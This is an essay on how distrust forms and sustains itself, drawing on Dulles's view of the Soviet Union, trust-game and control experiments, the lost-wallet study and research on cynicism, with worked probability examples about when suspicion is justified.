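Political scientists and historians have looked for this pattern in John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. Stalin died a few weeks after Dulles took office, and the new Soviet leaders made a series of conciliatory gestures that people in the West called a "peace offensive". In *The Belief System and National Images* (1962), the political scientist Ole Holsti examined how Dulles interpreted Soviet behaviour.

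Holsti extracted more than 3,500 judgements about the Soviet Union from 434 documents containing Dulles's public statements, including speeches, press conferences and testimony to Congress. He reduced each judgement to a simple form, such as "the Soviet Union opposes American interests", and scored how favourable or unfavourable it was. He sorted the judgements under four headings: how friendly or hostile Soviet policy was, how strong the country was, how well its policies were succeeding, and how good or bad it was in general. Then he examined how closely the average scores rose and fell together over the years.

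Dulles sometimes described Soviet policy as less hostile, but his general opinion of the country hardly changed when he did, which suggests that he didn't take the lower hostility as a sign of better intentions. Instead, he tended to describe the Soviet Union as weaker and less successful in those periods. Holsti called this way of thinking the "inherent bad faith" model. A person who uses it assumes that an opponent is hostile by nature and will behave well only when it has to.

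Someone who assumes Soviet bad faith can take any Soviet act as support for the same policy, reading threats as a sign that pressure is needed and concessions as a sign that it is working. *The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* finds this reasoning in Dulles's public treatment of the Soviet peace offensive and disarmament proposals. It traces the habit to his tendency to credit himself for good outcomes and blame bad ones on things he couldn't control.

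Dulles also had a theory that explained Soviet concessions in advance. *American Perceptions of Destalinisation and Leadership Change in the Soviet Union, 1953-56* (Ullrich, 2014) describes his devotion to Stalin's *Problems of Leninism*, of which he owned four copies. Because communist writings taught tactical retreat, he could regard a concession as an application of the doctrine. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, told him that the doctrine had little to do with how the new leaders behaved, but failed to convince him.

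In May 1956 the Soviet government announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles remarked, as Taiwan Today reported, that he would rather have the Russians on guard duty than making atomic bombs. If keeping soldiers and releasing them were both threats, he could learn nothing about Soviet intentions from the size of the Soviet army. President Eisenhower thought the announcement less sinister. According to *Pre-press conference briefings, May 23, 1956 (1956)*, he said that the Soviets were only adopting a "new look" like the one his own government had adopted a couple of years earlier, when it began to rely more on nuclear weapons and less on troops. Eisenhower did not credit the Soviets with goodwill either, but he attributed their decision to a motive his own government had shared.

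### Was Dulles's belief really self-sealing?

Holsti's study can't settle this, because he coded only what Dulles said in public, and Dulles had reasons to sound unyielding whatever he thought. Dulles was trying to hold together an alliance that depended on fear of the Soviet Union, and Ullrich cites later work by Holsti showing that Dulles believed fear was a better basis for unity than hope. At home, Senator Joseph McCarthy and his supporters were ready to attack anyone who seemed soft on communism. Dulles may also have been right that weakness lay behind some Soviet concessions. If the Soviet Union had made concessions only when it was weak, an accurate observer would have produced the same pattern of scores.

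The historian John Lewis Gaddis points to signs of a more flexible Dulles, including a peace proposal that Dulles discussed with Eisenhower in autumn 1953 and his suggestion of a bargain with the Russians over Korea and Germany. Ullrich finds this evidence unconvincing, because the proposal went nowhere and a man who distrusted the Soviets completely might still have bargained with them.

According to Time's *Foreign Relations The Acid Test*, Dulles believed in late 1955 that the Russians needed a breathing spell and would make concessions to get it. He was again attributing Soviet conciliation to weakness. But he also thought that nations could become "creatures of their own behavior", so that leaders who talked about peace for long enough might find themselves obliged to pursue it. He therefore accepted that conciliation could become genuine even if it began as a trick.

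Before the foreign ministers met in Geneva, Eisenhower called the meeting "the acid test" of Soviet intentions. Dulles hoped it would achieve the reunification of Germany, but the ministers didn't agree on it. This was a poor test of peaceful intentions, since even a Soviet government that wanted peace might have refused to give up East Germany. Failing a test is weak evidence of hostility when a friendly opponent would probably fail it too.

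Dulles eventually changed his mind, which is the best evidence that he could be persuaded. Ullrich argues that for three years most American policymakers, including Dulles, rejected the signs of change in Moscow because they were sure that the new leaders were still Stalinists. Then, in February 1956, Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin in a closed session of a Communist Party congress. Ullrich finds the first indisputable evidence of a new view in Dulles's private remarks that April. Dulles kept this view largely to himself, which may be why it doesn't show in a study of his speeches.

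The speech was much harder to explain away than the earlier gestures. Stalinists who wanted to fool the West could easily have offered talks or released some soldiers, but they would hardly have attacked Stalin at a closed meeting of their own party. Some American officials still suspected that the Soviets were using the rejection of Stalin to undermine the West.

The three years of small signals should have had some effect too. By Bayes' rule, many weak pieces of evidence can add up to as much as one strong piece. But people who examine each signal separately and decide that it changes nothing will still hold their original belief, just as firmly, after the hundredth. A merely strong belief can be very hard to tell from a self-sealing one until something as dramatic as Khrushchev's speech happens.

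### Deceivers do imitate goodwill

Dulles had good reasons for doubt. Soviet leaders had made peaceful gestures before, with no lasting result. Ullrich cites the political scientist Deborah Welch Larson, who points out that aggressive states have an incentive to seem conciliatory so that others will lower their guard. Many Western officials believed the Soviets were trying to divide the alliance, and Ullrich accepts that they were partly right. In November 1956, months after Dulles had privately changed his mind, Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary. *Force and Accommodation* criticises American governments of the period for neglecting conciliation, but includes Hungary among the Soviet actions that gave them real grounds for distrust.

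An observer can be right to give a friendly act no weight. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the most aggressive governments call themselves doves, just as most peaceful ones do, so an observer who was 90 per cent sure that a government was hostile can reasonably be just as sure after hearing its announcement.

Some friendly acts would require too much sacrifice from a deceiver, so they can be good evidence even to a suspicious person. It is a mistake to assume that deceivers would imitate these acts as readily as easy ones. Time can also provide evidence, because deceivers gain nothing until they exploit someone. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that an acquaintance is a deceiver, and that a deceiver would take advantage of you at one opportunity in ten, while an honest person never would. After ten opportunities without harm, you should be about 76 per cent sure, and after forty, about 12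 per cent.

That calculation assumes that the opportunities to cheat are alike, but a patient deceiver may be waiting for a better one. Ten repaid loans of $20 are good evidence that the borrower will repay another $20 loan, but poor evidence that he will repay $20,000, because a swindler hoping for the larger loan would have repaid the first ten too.

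## How expecting defection produces it

Mitchell may have been wrong about Sabien at the start of their quarrel, but by the end Sabien really was angry with him. A suspicious person can change how others behave by provoking the treatment they fear. They can also drive away people who would have treated them well, which changes only whom they meet. And if they avoid the risks that would show them trust is safe, their beliefs won't improve even if everyone nearby is honest.

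### Competitors who meet only competitors

*Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others* (Kelley and Stahelski, 1970) draws on prisoner's dilemma experiments in which people first chose whether to aim for a good result for both players or to look after their own score. The researchers then paired people with the same or different aims for many rounds. Two cooperators usually went on cooperating, but a cooperator paired with a competitor soon began to defect as well. When asked to guess their partner's original aim, cooperators were fairly good at recognising competitors, but competitors often mistook cooperators for competitors because the cooperators were by then defecting too.

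Kelley and Stahelski inferred that cooperators and competitors will come to hold different views of humanity. Suppose half the people in a town are cooperators. A cooperator who deals with ten of them will find about five who cooperate and five who don't, and will conclude that people vary. A competitor who deals with the same ten will provoke the cooperators among them into competing too, and will conclude that everyone competes.

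The claim about beliefs has been harder to confirm than the claim about behaviour. In *Role enactment versus typology*, Bixenstine, Lowenfeld and Englehart (1981) judged that earlier tests had left the claim about beliefs in some doubt. Competitors might also simply assume that other people resemble them. Evidence for the claim about behaviour comes from *Locomotion in Social Dilemmas*, in which Van Lange and Visser (1999) compared partners who always cooperated, partners who never did and partners who copied the other player's last move. The partners who never cooperated received relatively little cooperation.

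However, these competitors were pursuing an aim, and some would have defected even against a partner they trusted. To show that expecting defection can also cause it, a researcher has to create that expectation in people who had no reason of their own to hold it.

### An expectation planted at random

*Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction* (1978), by Mark Snyder and William Swann, describes an experiment in which expecting hostility helped produce it. Pairs of men competed in a test of reaction speed, and each could use a blast of noise to distract the other. The researchers told some of the men that their opponent was hostile and others that he wasn't, regardless of what he was like. The men who expected hostility used louder noise. Their opponents, who didn't know about the label, replied with louder noise of their own, and so came to look hostile.

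Each opponent then played against a newcomer who had heard nothing about him. Snyder and Swann had encouraged some opponents to see their use of the noise as a sign of their own character, and others to see it as a response to the situation. Only those who attributed it to their character stayed hostile towards the newcomer. A false expectation can therefore affect how its target treats other people later, but in this experiment it did so only when the target came to believe it himself.

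The design made it easy to provoke people because it gave them a contest and a weapon, and few other ways to respond. By contrast, someone who gets a curt message from a colleague can ask what is wrong, assume the colleague is having a bad day, or stay away.

### When checking on people offends them

Most distrust is milder than a blast of noise, as when an employer asks for timesheets or a friend asks for a receipt. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested whether precautions like these can reduce effort. One player, the worker, received 120 points and could give any number of them to another player, the employer, who received two points for each one given. The employer could either leave the worker free to choose or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the session. Workers said in advance how much they would give in each case.

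A selfish worker would give nothing if left free and the minimum if controlled, so an employer who expected selfishness should always impose the minimum. But when the minimum was 5 points, workers gave about 25 on average if the employer left them free and only 12 if the employer imposed it. The averages were 23 and 17.5 with a minimum of 10, and about 27 and 25 with a minimum of 20. Most of the workers who gave less under control said they took it as a sign of distrust.

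A minimum makes the least generous workers give more, but it can also lead the others to give less. Suppose that without a minimum, four workers in ten would give nothing and the other six would give 40 points, for an average of 24. A minimum of 10 gets 10 points from each of the four. If the six take offence and drop to 25, the average falls to 19, and the employer is worse off for being suspicious. If they drop only to 35, the average rises to 25, and the employer is better off, although the minimum has still offended most of the workers.

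Later results look more like the second case. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011) repeated the low and medium versions four times with 476 people. It largely confirmed that control makes some workers give less, but the loss was usually too small to cancel the gain. However, when people were asked how motivated they would feel in imaginary workplaces, their answers were as negative as those Falk and Kosfeld had collected. When another 228 people played the game for a flat fee, so that giving points away cost them nothing, control once again did more harm than good. People may overestimate how generous trust would make them with their own money. If so, stories about how much people resent being checked will overstate the harm that resentment does.

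Outside the laboratory, the evidence conflicts. Herz and Zihlmann (2024), in *Adverse effects of control?*, added a control mechanism to an existing job on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Performance fell on difficult tasks but not on simple ones, and mainly among people who had been working for more than the money. Landry, Lange and colleagues, in *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, used data from nearly 3,000 households and found little sign of adverse effects. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) note that the share of people who dislike control has varied between laboratory studies in different countries, and suggest that local institutions may affect how people react to it.

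People seem to mind being singled out by a rule more than they mind the rule itself. In a version of the game where the two players had an informal agreement, a minimum imposed on one of them reduced effort as before, but a minimum imposed on both did not.

### Exact accounts among friends

Sabien's friend who pays for exactly $23 of food is also taking a precaution. A gift economy, in which people help each other without keeping count, depends on everyone believing that favors will roughly even out. Someone who settles every debt at once implies that they don't expect to be repaid in the ordinary course of things, or don't expect the friendship to last long enough for that to happen. Sabien likes giving and receiving money between friends, but objects to keeping accounts in place of generosity.

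Friends who keep exact accounts can still do each other favours. If a lift to the airport costs one friend $20 and is worth $50 to the other, they can agree on $35. But they have to negotiate the price, and many favours are too small to be worth that. *Trust as a personal resource* (Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues) makes the same point about business partners, who can leave details to a handshake if they trust each other and must otherwise write down what happens in every situation they can think of.

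The best-known evidence that keeping accounts can change a relationship comes from day-care centres in Haifa. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini report in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) that six centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, while four others did not. Lateness roughly doubled at the centres with the fine, and it stayed high after they dropped it. Perhaps the fine led parents to see the teachers' patience as a service they could buy rather than a favour they shouldn't abuse. That would fit Sabien's account, including his view that the damage is hard to undo. But parents also learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen to them if they were late, and some may simply have responded to that.

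In both cases, the people who set the terms had authority over everyone they dealt with. Sabien makes a stronger claim, that a single member of a group of equals can convert the others to keeping accounts. The findings from the Haifa centres and the laboratory employers do not test this.

### Left with worse company

Friends can leave, unlike the workers in these experiments. When Van Lange and Visser let players change how much they depended on their partner, those whose partner never cooperated reduced their dependence. Friends can do the same by no longer inviting someone.

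People may exclude a guarded person who has done nothing wrong. Fetchenhauer and colleagues argue that we tend to assume people judge others by themselves, so someone who suspects everyone of cheating looks like a cheat. Sabien adds that relaxed groups can't easily make an exception for someone who is trying to change. He believes that most bad behaviour is learned and much of it is reversible, but that a group can't both help someone recover and enjoy the things that depend on nobody needing to recover. He admits it is hard to tell people who spread misery from people who have only suffered it.

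When trustworthy people form circles closed to outsiders, those left out are more likely to be betrayed. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, of whom 800 are trustworthy. If 500 of the trustworthy people form closed circles, 300 trustworthy people and 200 untrustworthy ones remain. Nobody has become less honest, and 80 per cent of the town is still trustworthy, but only 60 per cent of the people an outsider can meet are. An outsider who trusts three of them has a 78 per cent chance of at least one betrayal, compared with 49 per cent for someone who could choose from the whole town. The predators in Sabien's account, who can pass for trustworthy, would make the outsider's odds even worse.

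The best long-term data fit this account, but they fit others too. Stavrova, Ehlebracht and Vohs (2020) investigated how people become cynical, building on earlier findings that cynics have more conflict at work, more trouble in their marriages and less support from others. According to Fetchenhauer and colleagues, the 2020 research included a study that followed nearly 20,000 Americans for four years. People who held more cynical beliefs later experienced more disrespect, and people who experienced disrespect later became more cynical, which matches the loop Sabien describes. But cynics might meet more disrespect because they provoke it, because considerate people avoid them or because they see disrespect where none was intended, and a study that relies on people's reports of their own treatment can't easily distinguish these explanations.

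### The evidence that distrust never collects

Even if nobody provokes or avoids anyone, a distrustful person can stay wrong for life. You usually find out when someone you trusted cheats you, but not when someone you refused to trust would have been honest.

*Why So Cynical?* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2010) tested this idea. According to Jeremy Dean's summary, *The Trust Gap*, 120 people each watched 56 short videos of strangers and decided whether to entrust each one with €7.50. If they sent the money, it grew to €30, and the stranger could split it evenly or keep it all. The sender ended up with €15 or nothing, so sending earned more on average than keeping the €7.50 if more than half of the strangers would share.

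Participants expected 52 per cent of the strangers to share, which made sending money barely worthwhile. In fact 80 per cent did, so sending €7.50 brought back €12 on average. Offering participants money for accurate estimates didn't make them less pessimistic.

The researchers varied what participants learned about the strangers' choices as they went along. One group learned nothing. Another learned what a stranger had done only after deciding to trust that stranger, as in ordinary life. The last group learned what every stranger had done. This group became more trusting as the videos went on, raising their estimate to 71 per cent and sending the money about 70 per cent of the time. The other two groups did not learn that they had been too pessimistic. Fetchenhauer and colleagues later wrote that full information made the bias vanish, but 71 per cent is still below 80, and the original paper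 reports only a reduction in cynicism.

It is a little surprising that people who saw the results of their own trust learned so little, since most of the strangers they trusted must have shared. They may have attributed each success to their skill at picking people, which would leave their opinion of people in general unchanged. For example, someone who trusts half the strangers and sees 80 per cent of those share can still believe that only 52 per cent of all the strangers would share, if they think just 24 per cent of those they didn't trust would have done so.

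The problem is worse for people who give up on trust altogether. Imagine a newcomer who trusts one person after another but stops for good as soon as betrayals outnumber successes. Let x be the chance that this ever happens if 80 per cent of people are trustworthy. The first person betrays the newcomer with probability 0.2. Otherwise the newcomer is one success ahead, and stops only after losing that lead and then falling one behind. Each of those steps has probability x, so x = 0.2 + 0.8x², which gives x = 0.25. A quarter of newcomers therefore end up permanently distrustful in a town where four people in five are honest. Among the outsiders in the last example, where 60 per cent are trustworthy, the figure is two thirds, although trusting people there would still make money on average in a game like Fetchenhauer and Dunning's.

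Nearly all the mistakes that persist are of trusting too little, because people who trust too readily keep getting evidence that can correct them, while people who trust too little have stopped getting it. People do not usually give up on trust so completely, partly because distrust is rude. Fetchenhauer and colleagues cite research showing that people are reluctant to signal distrust and feel bad when they consider it, so politeness may lead them to take chances on others that they would otherwise avoid, and so to learn whether those others can be trusted.

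The evidence that people are too pessimistic is strong, at least in games of this kind. Fetchenhauer and colleagues report that typically about 75 per cent of people prove trustworthy, and that participants guess 20 to 30 per cent too low. They found an underestimate of at least 15 per cent in each of 51 seminars for senior managers of an international bank. Missing feedback may not be the only cause. *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, a later paper by Fetchenhauer and colleagues, mentions the theory that people err towards suspicion because misplaced trust does more harm than misplaced suspicion. That could explain why people's first guesses are too low, but not why seeing every result changed their guesses so much.

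### Does studying game theory make people defect?

If expectations can spread from person to person, they might also spread from a textbook. Economics students learn models in which everyone looks after themselves, and they learn that the rational choice in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect.

*Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, makes the best-known case that expecting defection affects behaviour. In their prisoner's dilemma games, economics students defected about 60 per cent of the time and other students about 39 per cent. The gap almost disappeared when players could promise each other to cooperate, although nothing enforced the promises. The researchers also surveyed students at the start and end of a term. They asked whether the students would return a lost envelope of cash or report a billing error in their favour,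 and whether they expected others to. Students in an introductory economics class taught by a game theory specialist became more cynical than students in an astronomy class. Students in a second economics class, taught by a specialist in economic development, fell in between.

The obvious objection is that selfish people may choose to study economics. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier found support for this at the University of Zurich, where students decide each term whether to give money to two funds for fellow students in need. They concluded in 2003 that economics students gave less because more selfish people chose the subject, not because the teaching made them so. Anthony Yezer, Robert Goldfarb and Paul Poppen doubted that there was a real difference. They left envelopes containing $10 in university classrooms, and people returned 56 per cent of those left in economics classes but only 31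 per cent of those left in others. The experiment used just 64 envelopes, so it is weak evidence that economists are more honest, but it is a good reason not to treat a laboratory game as a measure of character.

Daniele Girardi and colleagues tested this more directly in *Does Studying Economics Make You Selfish?* (2024). They measured how students' generosity and beliefs about others changed over a term of intermediate microeconomics, and compared the changes with those of students who weren't taking it. None of the four versions of the course had a clear effect on either. One term may be too short to change anyone, and intermediate students have already studied some economics. Still, the best evidence now suggests that most of the gap Frank and his colleagues found existed before the students enrolled.

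The political theorist S. M. Amadae makes a broader argument that experiments on students can't settle. In an interview summarised in Center for Humane Technology's *The World That Game Theory Built*, she says that people invented game theory for particular purposes and now mistake it for a description of human nature. Mathematicians first used it to analyse parlour games, and strategists and economists then applied it to nuclear deterrence and economic policy. She argues that when people believe everyone is a ruthless competitor and anyone who isn't will lose, they act in ways that make the belief true. She worries that developers are now building AI systems as the same kind of strategic actor because they believe an arms race is already under way, and that this will reinforce the logic.

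Amadae's students in Finland, a country with a high level of trust, "just cooperate" when she teaches them the prisoner's dilemma. This shows that defecting isn't everyone's natural response. It doesn't show that the theory would corrupt the students if they took it to heart, and they evidently heard it and cooperated anyway. According to the summary, Amadae also objects that game theory treats everything of value as scarce, so that one person's gain is another's loss. Some games are like that, but in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt all the players can gain together.

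Her practical advice is sounder. She suggests asking yourself whether you would cooperate if the other person already had. Someone who can honestly answer yes is playing a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

### How far one person's expectation reaches

Psychologists have studied self-fulfilling expectations most thoroughly in schools, where a teacher's opinion of a pupil may affect how well the pupil does. Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed 35 years of this research in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2005) and concluded that the effects are real but usually small, though they may be large for pupils from stigmatised groups. The effects were more likely to fade than to build up. When teachers predict their pupils' results correctly, it is mostly because they have judged the pupils accurately.

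Small effects can still form a loop, but the loop doesn't necessarily keep growing. Suppose that when one person becomes 10 points more suspicious, the other becomes 5 points colder, and that this coldness makes the first person another 2.5 points more suspicious. Each circuit then adds a quarter of what the last one did, and the suspicion levels off at about 13.3 points. It would grow without limit only if each circuit added at least as much as the one before. For most pairs of people, Sabien's loop probably makes a bad start somewhat worse and then stops. Some groups may do worse. Fetchenhauer and colleagues describe research that measured trust and conflict in work teams six times over ten months, and most of the teams showed a spiral, upwards or downwards.

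People also resist expectations that contradict what they already believe about themselves. In *A Battle of Wills* (1984), Swann and Robert Ely gave interviewers false ideas about whether the people they were about to meet were outgoing or shy. Interviewees who were sure of their own personality generally behaved in keeping with it, and the interviewers changed their minds. Interviewees behaved as the interviewers expected only when the interviewers were confident and the interviewees were unsure of themselves. An old friend who knows she is honest is therefore unlikely to become dishonest because someone doubts her, though she may well stop visiting that person.

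Hopeful expectations have limits too. A competitor who wants the higher score will defect against a trusting partner as readily as against a suspicious one. In a large group, one person's trust can also achieve much less than one person's distrust. In the effort game that van Huyck and his colleagues ran, one hopeful player could not raise the group's result, though one frightened player could lower it for everyone.

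## When cynical expectations are correct

Zack Davis grants that expectations can be self-fulfilling, since someone who insists on immediate repayment in full will discourage generosity among the people they deal with. But he doubts that this explains much of the difference between trusting and distrusting groups, which he suspects comes mainly from how trustworthy their members were to begin with. If he is right, many cynics are describing the people around them accurately, and those people would go on cheating however hopeful everyone became.

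Sabien's essay names Davis as someone who has never seen high trust in action. But Sabien also admires how well Davis copes with liars, thieves and pickpockets, and considers his tactics entirely appropriate in such company. When he hears the stories of other people in the Dark World, he nearly always finds their reasons for suspicion sound. Both men therefore accept that suspicion can be correct, but they disagree about why the people around a suspicious person cheat and whether anything would make them stop.

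### Bad neighbours or bad expectations

The clearest test would be to move people between groups at random. Suppose staff in one office do their share of the chores 90 per cent of the time, and staff in another, with the same pay and rules, do theirs 40 per cent of the time. A researcher moves a few randomly chosen people from the second office to the first, and after some months they do their share 75 per cent of the time. Their new surroundings then account for 35 points of the 50-point gap, and whatever they brought with them accounts for the other 15. The researcher can't rely on people who choose to move, because those who leave an uncooperative office may never have fitted in there.

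In one of the stag hunts that Dal Bó and colleagues ran, nearly everyone in one session came to cooperate, while few did in another. It is unlikely that the first session happened to attract far more trustworthy students. The experiment doesn't show how often real groups come to differ in cooperation without first differing in trustworthiness.

Distrust may also make people less trustworthy over time. *‘Do Good, Expect the Worst’*, a 2025 paper on cynicism and helping, argues that cynical people are worse at recognising what others feel and so may be less inclined to help them. If so, a group that became cynical long ago could have less helpful members today. Anyone measuring the group now would find a real difference in character, as Davis expects, but distrust would have helped to cause it.

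It is easier to test whether suspicious people immediately provoke bad treatment. A researcher can look at how people treat a stranger, who has had no chance to offend them.

### Seventeen thousand lost wallets

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant handed each wallet to an employee at the counter of a bank, hotel, museum, post office, police station or similar place. The assistant claimed to have found it in the street, asked the employee to take care of it and hurried out. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a key, a grocery list and business cards with the owner's name and email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers waited 100 days to see which employees would write to the owner.

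Employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with it. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried wallets containing $94.15, and employees reported even more of those. The researchers checked some of the wallets and recovered more than 98 per cent of the money, so employees weren't keeping the cash and returning the rest.

The researchers suggest that employees reported wallets partly out of concern for the owner and partly to avoid feeling like thieves. Employees were about 9 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key in it than one with the same money and no key. The key was valuable only to the owner, so some employees evidently cared about the owner's trouble. In surveys, people also said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held.

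The team then asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading academic economists to predict the results for the United States, and offered the public a bonus for accuracy.

| Money in the wallet | Reported in the US, Britain and Poland | Public's prediction for the US | Economists' prediction for the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

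Cohn concluded, in the University of Zurich's announcement, that we "mistakenly assume that our fellow human beings are selfish". The bottom row of the table supports him for the public, but the top row does not, because both groups greatly overestimated how many people would return an empty wallet. According to *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the experts overestimated cooperation overall. The public's average prediction across the three rows was also too high, but only by about 5 points, which means little because the predictions cover one country and the results cover three.

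People were wrong about what keeps others honest. Sixty-four per cent of the public predicted that reporting would fall as the money increased. People also expected employees to write the email when there was nothing to steal, but about half didn't. In this experiment, a cynic who predicted laziness would have done much better than one who predicted theft.

Critics have asked whether the experiment made people look too honest. Ethics Unwrapped's *Lost Wallet Found Honesty* points out that the assistant had apparently just chosen not to keep the wallet, which may have prompted the employee to be honest too. Smithsonian Magazine's *People Are Surprisingly Honest About Returning Lost Wallets* asks whether people would do the same outside work or if they had found the wallet themselves. Security cameras, witnesses and state laws on lost property made no meaningful difference to the effect of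 the money, so fear of getting caught probably doesn't explain that effect. But employees may take pride in doing their job properly, a motive that someone who finds a wallet alone on a street wouldn't have. These are good reasons to doubt that 72 per cent of people would return a wallet they found on the pavement, but weaker reasons to doubt that money made employees more honest, because the assistants used the same script whatever the wallet held.

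Davis's best evidence is the variation between countries. Average reporting rates ranged from 14 per cent to 76 per cent, and most of that variation remained after Cohn and colleagues controlled for national wealth. Suspicious owners cannot have caused the low rates, because the owners did not exist. Someone who grew up in the country with the lowest rate and expects strangers to keep lost property is correct about that country, but would be wrong about the country with the highest rate.

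Some of the gap may reflect how readily employees in different countries email strangers, since email was the only way to report a wallet. The experiment also rules out only provocation by the person who lost the wallet. An employee who thinks everyone else would keep it may feel less like a thief for keeping it too, so widespread distrust in a country could still lower its reporting rate.

### Do cynics do better?

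Cynics don't end up richer than other people, as they might be expected to if cynicism mainly saved people from swindlers. In *Cynical beliefs about human nature and income* (2016), Stavrova and Ehlebracht used two surveys that followed Americans and found that people who began with a more cynical view of human nature earned less two and nine years later. In Germany, cynical people's incomes grew more slowly over nine years. Differences in personality did not account for the link.

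To explain the result, the two psychologists propose that cynics turn down chances to cooperate and put too many resources into monitoring people and guarding against exploitation. According to a University of Cologne summary, cynics lose more from missed cooperation than they save by protecting themselves.

Using data from 41 countries, the researchers found that cynicism did less harm to incomes where people seldom helped one another, where murder was common and where most people were cynical. A trusting person in such countries has fewer honest partners to find, and so gains less by looking for them.

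Many people also think that cynics are clever. In an experiment in *The cynical genius illusion* (Stavrova and Ehlebracht, 2019), 195 people had to assign tasks either to someone with a cynical view of human nature or to an idealist. They chose the cynic 70 per cent of the time for mental tasks, such as solving a maths problem, but only 6 per cent of the time for social tasks, such as cheering up a lovesick teenager. When a second version described the other person's views as "positive" instead of "idealistic", the figure for mental tasks fell to 56 per cent, so part of the preference for cynics was probably a prejudice against idealists.

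Among 9,197 German adults, those who did better on tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and science tended to be less cynical, with a correlation of −0.25. Teenagers who scored higher on a reasoning test at 16 to 18 also tended to be less cynical when asked one to seven years later, with a correlation of −0.17. Both links are modest, and the stronger one accounts for about 6 per cent of the differences in cynicism between people.

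In data from nearly 200,000 adults in 30 countries, Stavrova and Ehlebracht found that more able people were cynical mainly where corruption was widespread and the rule of law weak, while less able people were cynical wherever they lived. They suggest that cynicism is a sensible default for people who can't tell whether they live in a corrupt place or an honest one. But they also mention that more able people may be better at avoiding deceit. If so, less able people in an honest country may be deceived more often than their compatriots, and their cynicism may be accurate about their own lives.

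Jeremy Clifton and Peter Meindl (2021) studied primal world beliefs, which are beliefs about the general character of the world, such as that it is safe or dangerous. About half the parents they surveyed thought it best for their children to see the world as dangerous. Yet across dozens of occupations, people with a darker view of the world were hardly ever better off. They tended to report less success, worse health and less satisfaction with their lives.

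Sabien has some sympathy for such parents. He discusses the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which a brutal grandfather hardens his grandson for a universe where many creatures really are trying to eat him. The boy does need to be tougher, but in becoming so he could lose the kindness that makes his life worth living. The grandfather, who lost his own kindness long ago, can't decide how much of the boy's to destroy.

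None of these surveys can show that cynicism caused the worse results. Measuring cynicism first and income years later rules out the later income as a cause of the earlier cynicism, but a declining town, a long illness or a prejudiced employer could still have made someone both cynical and poor. Stavrova, Ehlebracht and Vohs (2020), in *Victims, Perpetrators, or Both?*, found that people who experienced more disrespect were more cynical in 28 of 29 countries, and disrespect could also hold back a career.

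The surveys also cannot show that the cynics were mistaken. A man who lives among swindlers may be both poor and cynical because of them, and he would not get richer by trusting them. Advice to be less cynical could ruin him even if it suits the average person in a survey.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

A person can also be right to refuse trust without being cynical. Imagine a shopkeeper who sells on credit. She makes $30 if a customer pays and loses $70 worth of goods if the customer doesn't. Selling on credit is worthwhile only if the chance of payment is above the belief threshold, which here is 70/(70 + 30), or 70 per cent. If she thinks 65 per cent of her customers would pay, she should refuse them credit, even though she believes most of them are honest.

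Now suppose that 80 per cent would pay, so that credit earns her $10 per customer on average. If she lowers her estimate to 65 per cent to be safe, she will refuse everyone and lose that $10 each time. She would be counting the danger twice, because the 70 per cent threshold already allows for a default costing more than a sale earns. According to the error management theory that Stavrova and Ehlebracht describe, evolution may have given people this sort of bias, but someone who can work out the threshold would still do better with an accurate estimate.

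The threshold rises steeply when a single betrayal is irreversible. Suppose a customer wants credit for an order that would earn the shopkeeper $3,000, but a default would close the shop, which is worth $297,000 to her. She now needs a 99 per cent chance of payment to break even. Giving credit to a customer who is 98 per cent likely to pay would lose her $3,000 on average, so she should refuse, even though this customer is much more reliable than the ones she sells to every day.

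If each large customer is 99.5 per cent likely to pay, she gains $1,500 on average from each order. But if she accepts one a month for ten years, she has a 45 per cent chance of losing the shop. A few defaults on small orders would teach her how honest her customers are and let her adjust, but the first default on a large order ends the business, so she has to learn about her customers some other way.

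People's own good luck is weak evidence about rare disasters. Sabien quotes Scott Alexander, whose parents were horrified when he wanted to meet friends from the internet, in case they turned out to be kidnappers. Alexander has since met hundreds of them without harm, and he takes this as proof that his parents were wrong. If he met 300 and one meeting in a hundred led to harm, he would have had only a 5 per cent chance of avoiding it every time, so the true risk is probably lower. But 300 safe meetings don't rule out a risk of one in two hundred, which would be fine if the worst outcome were a dull evening but is far too high for kidnapping. To show that the risk is smaller still, he would need evidence from many more people, such as crime figures.

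Refusing to trust can also do irreversible harm. A patient who distrusts every surgeon avoids the careless ones, but may die of appendicitis. Because refusing is so dangerous here, the threshold for trust falls, and the patient should accept even a surgeon he seriously doubts. Whether refusal is justified therefore depends on what happens if nobody cooperates, as well as on whether a betrayal would be irreversible.

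### Predictions that help to make themselves true

So far, the customers' honesty has not depended on what the shopkeeper expects. When honesty does depend on expectations, a gloomy prediction can be accurate because people believe it.

A hypothetical village of 100 households has to repair a shared irrigation channel. Twenty households will help whatever happens, twenty never will, and the other sixty will help if they expect at least half the village to turn up. If a respected neighbour predicts that twenty households will come, and everyone believes it, the sixty stay at home and exactly twenty come. If the neighbour predicts eighty, and everyone believes that, the sixty join in and exactly eighty come. Either prediction would be accurate, so the neighbour's record of accuracy is no reason to prefer the gloomy one.

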